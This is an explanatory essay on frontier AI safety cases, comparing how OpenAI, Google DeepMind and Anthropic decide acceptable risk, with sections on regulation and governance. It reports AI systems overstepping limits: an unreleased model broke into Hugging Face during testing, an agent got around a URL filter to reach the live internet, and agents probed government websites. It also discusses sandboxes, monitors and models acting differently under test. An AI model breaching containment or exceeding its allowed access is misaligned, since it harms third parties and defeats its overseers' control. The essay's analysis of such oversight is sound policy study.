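Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that it is still safe enough to use. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives the system has to meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

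A developer can argue that a weak model is safe to release because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it won't use its abilities to cause harm. Both claims are harder to test, because attackers may find a way around the safeguards and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

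Suppose a developer wants to train a system that has a 1% chance of being harmful. The developer keeps it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which a harmful system would escape one time in 1,000. Monitoring would miss one escape in 100, and a missed escape would lead to catastrophe. If these failures are independent, the risk is:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

If someone finds a way out of the sandbox that a harmful system would certainly use, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see how much the conclusion depends on each claim, but the claims could still be false. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence also still applies, because a system that can defeat the sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor.

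A safety case also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to write that into the objectives, and a safety case could be rigorous and still show that a system has a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes extending the practice to training. It calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier model's reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

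By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. A staged release can start too late, and these reviews help because the company has to assess the risks before its own staff use the model widely.

### What counts as acceptable

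OpenAI requires safeguards on a High or Critical model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the running example, a system that scores 2 has a 7% chance of being harmful. Safeguards that would prevent 99% of the resulting catastrophes leave a risk of about 1 in 1,400, and safeguards that would prevent 99.9% leave about 1 in 14,000. A regulator with a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would allow release only in the second case, whereas OpenAI's wording could justify either releasing the system or holding it back in both cases.

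Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other models can do and how often similar harms have happened. It acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, so that they balance safety with innovation.

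When recommending how strongly to protect model weights, Google DeepMind compares benefits with drawbacks without assigning a number to either. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends only moderately strong protection, partly because defenders can adapt and stronger protection would slow innovation. For models that could automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends much stronger protection despite the drawbacks.

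In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The current policy instead recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. It does promise to publish regular risk reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why.

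These rules fit the categories discussed in earlier sections as follows:

| Rule | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind accepts the risk if a model reaches none of the listed levels | Ranking of levels | How much risk remains below the lowest level |
| OpenAI's safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Probability ceiling without a number | How low the risk must be |
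| Google DeepMind's remaining risk must be acceptable and its safeguards proportionate | Unnumbered ceiling combined with a weighing of costs and benefits | Both the ceiling and the exchange rate |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy required risk below acceptable levels | Probability ceiling without a number | How low the risk must be |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy asks whether benefits justify the risks | Weighing of costs and benefits | How much benefit justifies how much risk |

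None of the companies puts minimizing the risk of catastrophe above every other consideration. Anthropic's current policy allows it to accept extra risk if the benefits are large enough. OpenAI's framework doesn't include benefits in the test, but it allows OpenAI to release a model once the risk is low enough, without checking whether holding it back would be safer still.

None of these rules permanently bans the release of models with a particular ability, however dangerous, so a model that fails today could pass later with better safeguards. A company would withhold a model permanently only if it believed that no safeguard could ever be good enough, or if it adopted a rule that no evidence could satisfy.

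### When a rival's conduct changes the answer

All three companies' rules account for the possibility that other developers will be less careful. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

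Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, releasing a Google DeepMind model with that ability is less likely to add much risk. It doesn't list rivals' models as a reason to release models that could automate AI research, but it does consider how secure similar models are when deciding how well to protect the weights of its own.

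These clauses weaken the advantage of a fixed baseline. A model can cross OpenAI's threshold because it is far more useful to a novice than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI might then relax the safeguards because a rival's model is equally useful and less well protected. If each company does this in turn, safeguards weaken step by step despite the fixed baseline.

Anthropic gives a more general reason for taking rivals into account. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, it loses its ability to do safety research and the others set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic doesn't think this has happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

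Someone who ranks catastrophe first could accept this argument, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company is exaggerating what its rivals will do.

Anthropic makes two commitments to delay that depend on what its competitors do. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
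- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary until it can.

Neither commitment applies in a close race where one developer is careless. If Anthropic has three competitors at the same level and only two have strong safeguards, it isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful, so it has no commitment to delay. This may be the most dangerous situation of the three. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but it would make that decision using its own judgement at the time.

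If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models.

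Reactions to the new policy were mixed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some readers, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A promise that a company will drop under pressure gives less protection than it appears to, but removing it leaves staff and the public with less to hold the company to.

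One solution is for every developer to follow the same rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI for a series of shared thresholds. Every developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before training a system beyond each threshold. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and a shared rule would remove that disadvantage. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check, which are the hardest parts to agree on.

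### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report.

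At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming its members. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the company's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

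Outside reviewers can criticise a decision but can't block it. Anthropic has to arrange an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers publish their comments, as METR did with the August report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The companies therefore both set these thresholds and decide whether a model has met them.

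### What the law requires

Regulators have begun to require such rules but have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code must define and justify the criteria they will use to accept or reject a systemic risk, and may release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under those criteria. The code doesn't set a maximum probability, so two companies could set very different maximums and both comply.

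Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers this act and another law, and uses "systemic risk" for the dangers that either addresses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident.

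California's threshold is a sharp line of the kind Stefánsson criticised, since 51 deaths in one incident count as a catastrophe and 50 do not. The jump matters less here than under a lexical ranking, because California only requires developers to assess and manage risks above the line, not to give them priority over all benefits.

A harm threshold this low also covers disasters of very different sizes. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the smallest disaster above the threshold, and a company could reasonably want a much lower limit on its probability. In its main policy, Anthropic doesn't use the legal definition and instead uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. It covers California's requirements in a separate document.

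*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), the most detailed comparison of company frameworks, found that they have the same gap as the laws. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

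Almost none of the companies had set numeric limits on acceptable risk or specified the capability levels at which they would pause development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. These findings are compatible because a company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without specifying in advance which test result would make it stop.

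The criteria measure what a company has written down, so a low score isn't direct evidence that its models are dangerous. Some frameworks have also changed since they were scored. The scores are better evidence that outsiders can't predict release decisions, since a reader who knew a model's exact risk would still not know whether the company would release it. The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found wide differences between companies. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and OpenAI the best result for risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

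### OpenAI's August pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI's Astra was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required this slowdown.

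The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe, as a regulator does by making "harmful" the null hypothesis. In the running example, suppose the company acts on every system that scores above 0.36, the score below which only 5% of harmful systems fall. It then acts on 95% of harmful systems and 36% of safe ones. If it instead limited false alarms to 5% of safe systems, it would miss 36% of harmful ones, as calculated earlier. OpenAI chose the more cautious approach, which was easier to accept because a false alarm would only delay the work.

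The threshold explains only part of what OpenAI did that month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and because, in a separate incident, one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

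Astra wasn't involved in that incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of capability thresholds is that if a company underestimates a model's ability, the model doesn't trigger the safeguards that would have revealed the mistake.

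OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI also decided to revise its framework because the existing approach was insufficient.

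OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the highest danger level in its framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Critical rating therefore led to extra safeguards, and OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning.

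That is consistent with the rule, since OpenAI never promised to withhold Critical models permanently. Under the threshold, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before release, but it had to judge whether they were strong enough. It supported that judgement partly with a retrospective test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and it had since strengthened them for Astra. This is useful evidence about one known kind of failure, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet.

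OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to repair their own systems. Each such case is a small-scale false rejection, in which OpenAI releases the model but its filters block a safe and useful request.

### The September pause

An incident during training, not a capability threshold, triggered OpenAI's next pause. On 20 September, an AI agent was doing a search task using a stored copy of the web, because OpenAI had blocked its access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

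In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained the decision in terms of its safety case, which had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident showed that the assumption about access was false. As Ord and colleagues described, a flaw in an argument can matter more than the risk calculated from it. In the earlier sandbox example, the risk was 1,000 times higher without that assumption.

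OpenAI had written down its assumptions in the safety case, so when the incident contradicted one of them, the company could work out which other training runs depended on it. A capability threshold could not have exposed the problem in this way, because the incident undermined the reason for thinking the model safe, even though the model's abilities might not have changed.

But the safety case didn't determine how much to pause or when to start again. OpenAI could have stopped only the affected run, or only the runs that used the same filter. Its conditions for resuming were to confirm the repair and do further security testing. These conditions are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met them.

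Public pressure may also have influenced the decision, as lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer.

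OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It has since cut off its frontier training from the live internet completely, and reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make the original assumption more likely to hold and limit the damage if it fails again. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to need more pauses as AI develops.
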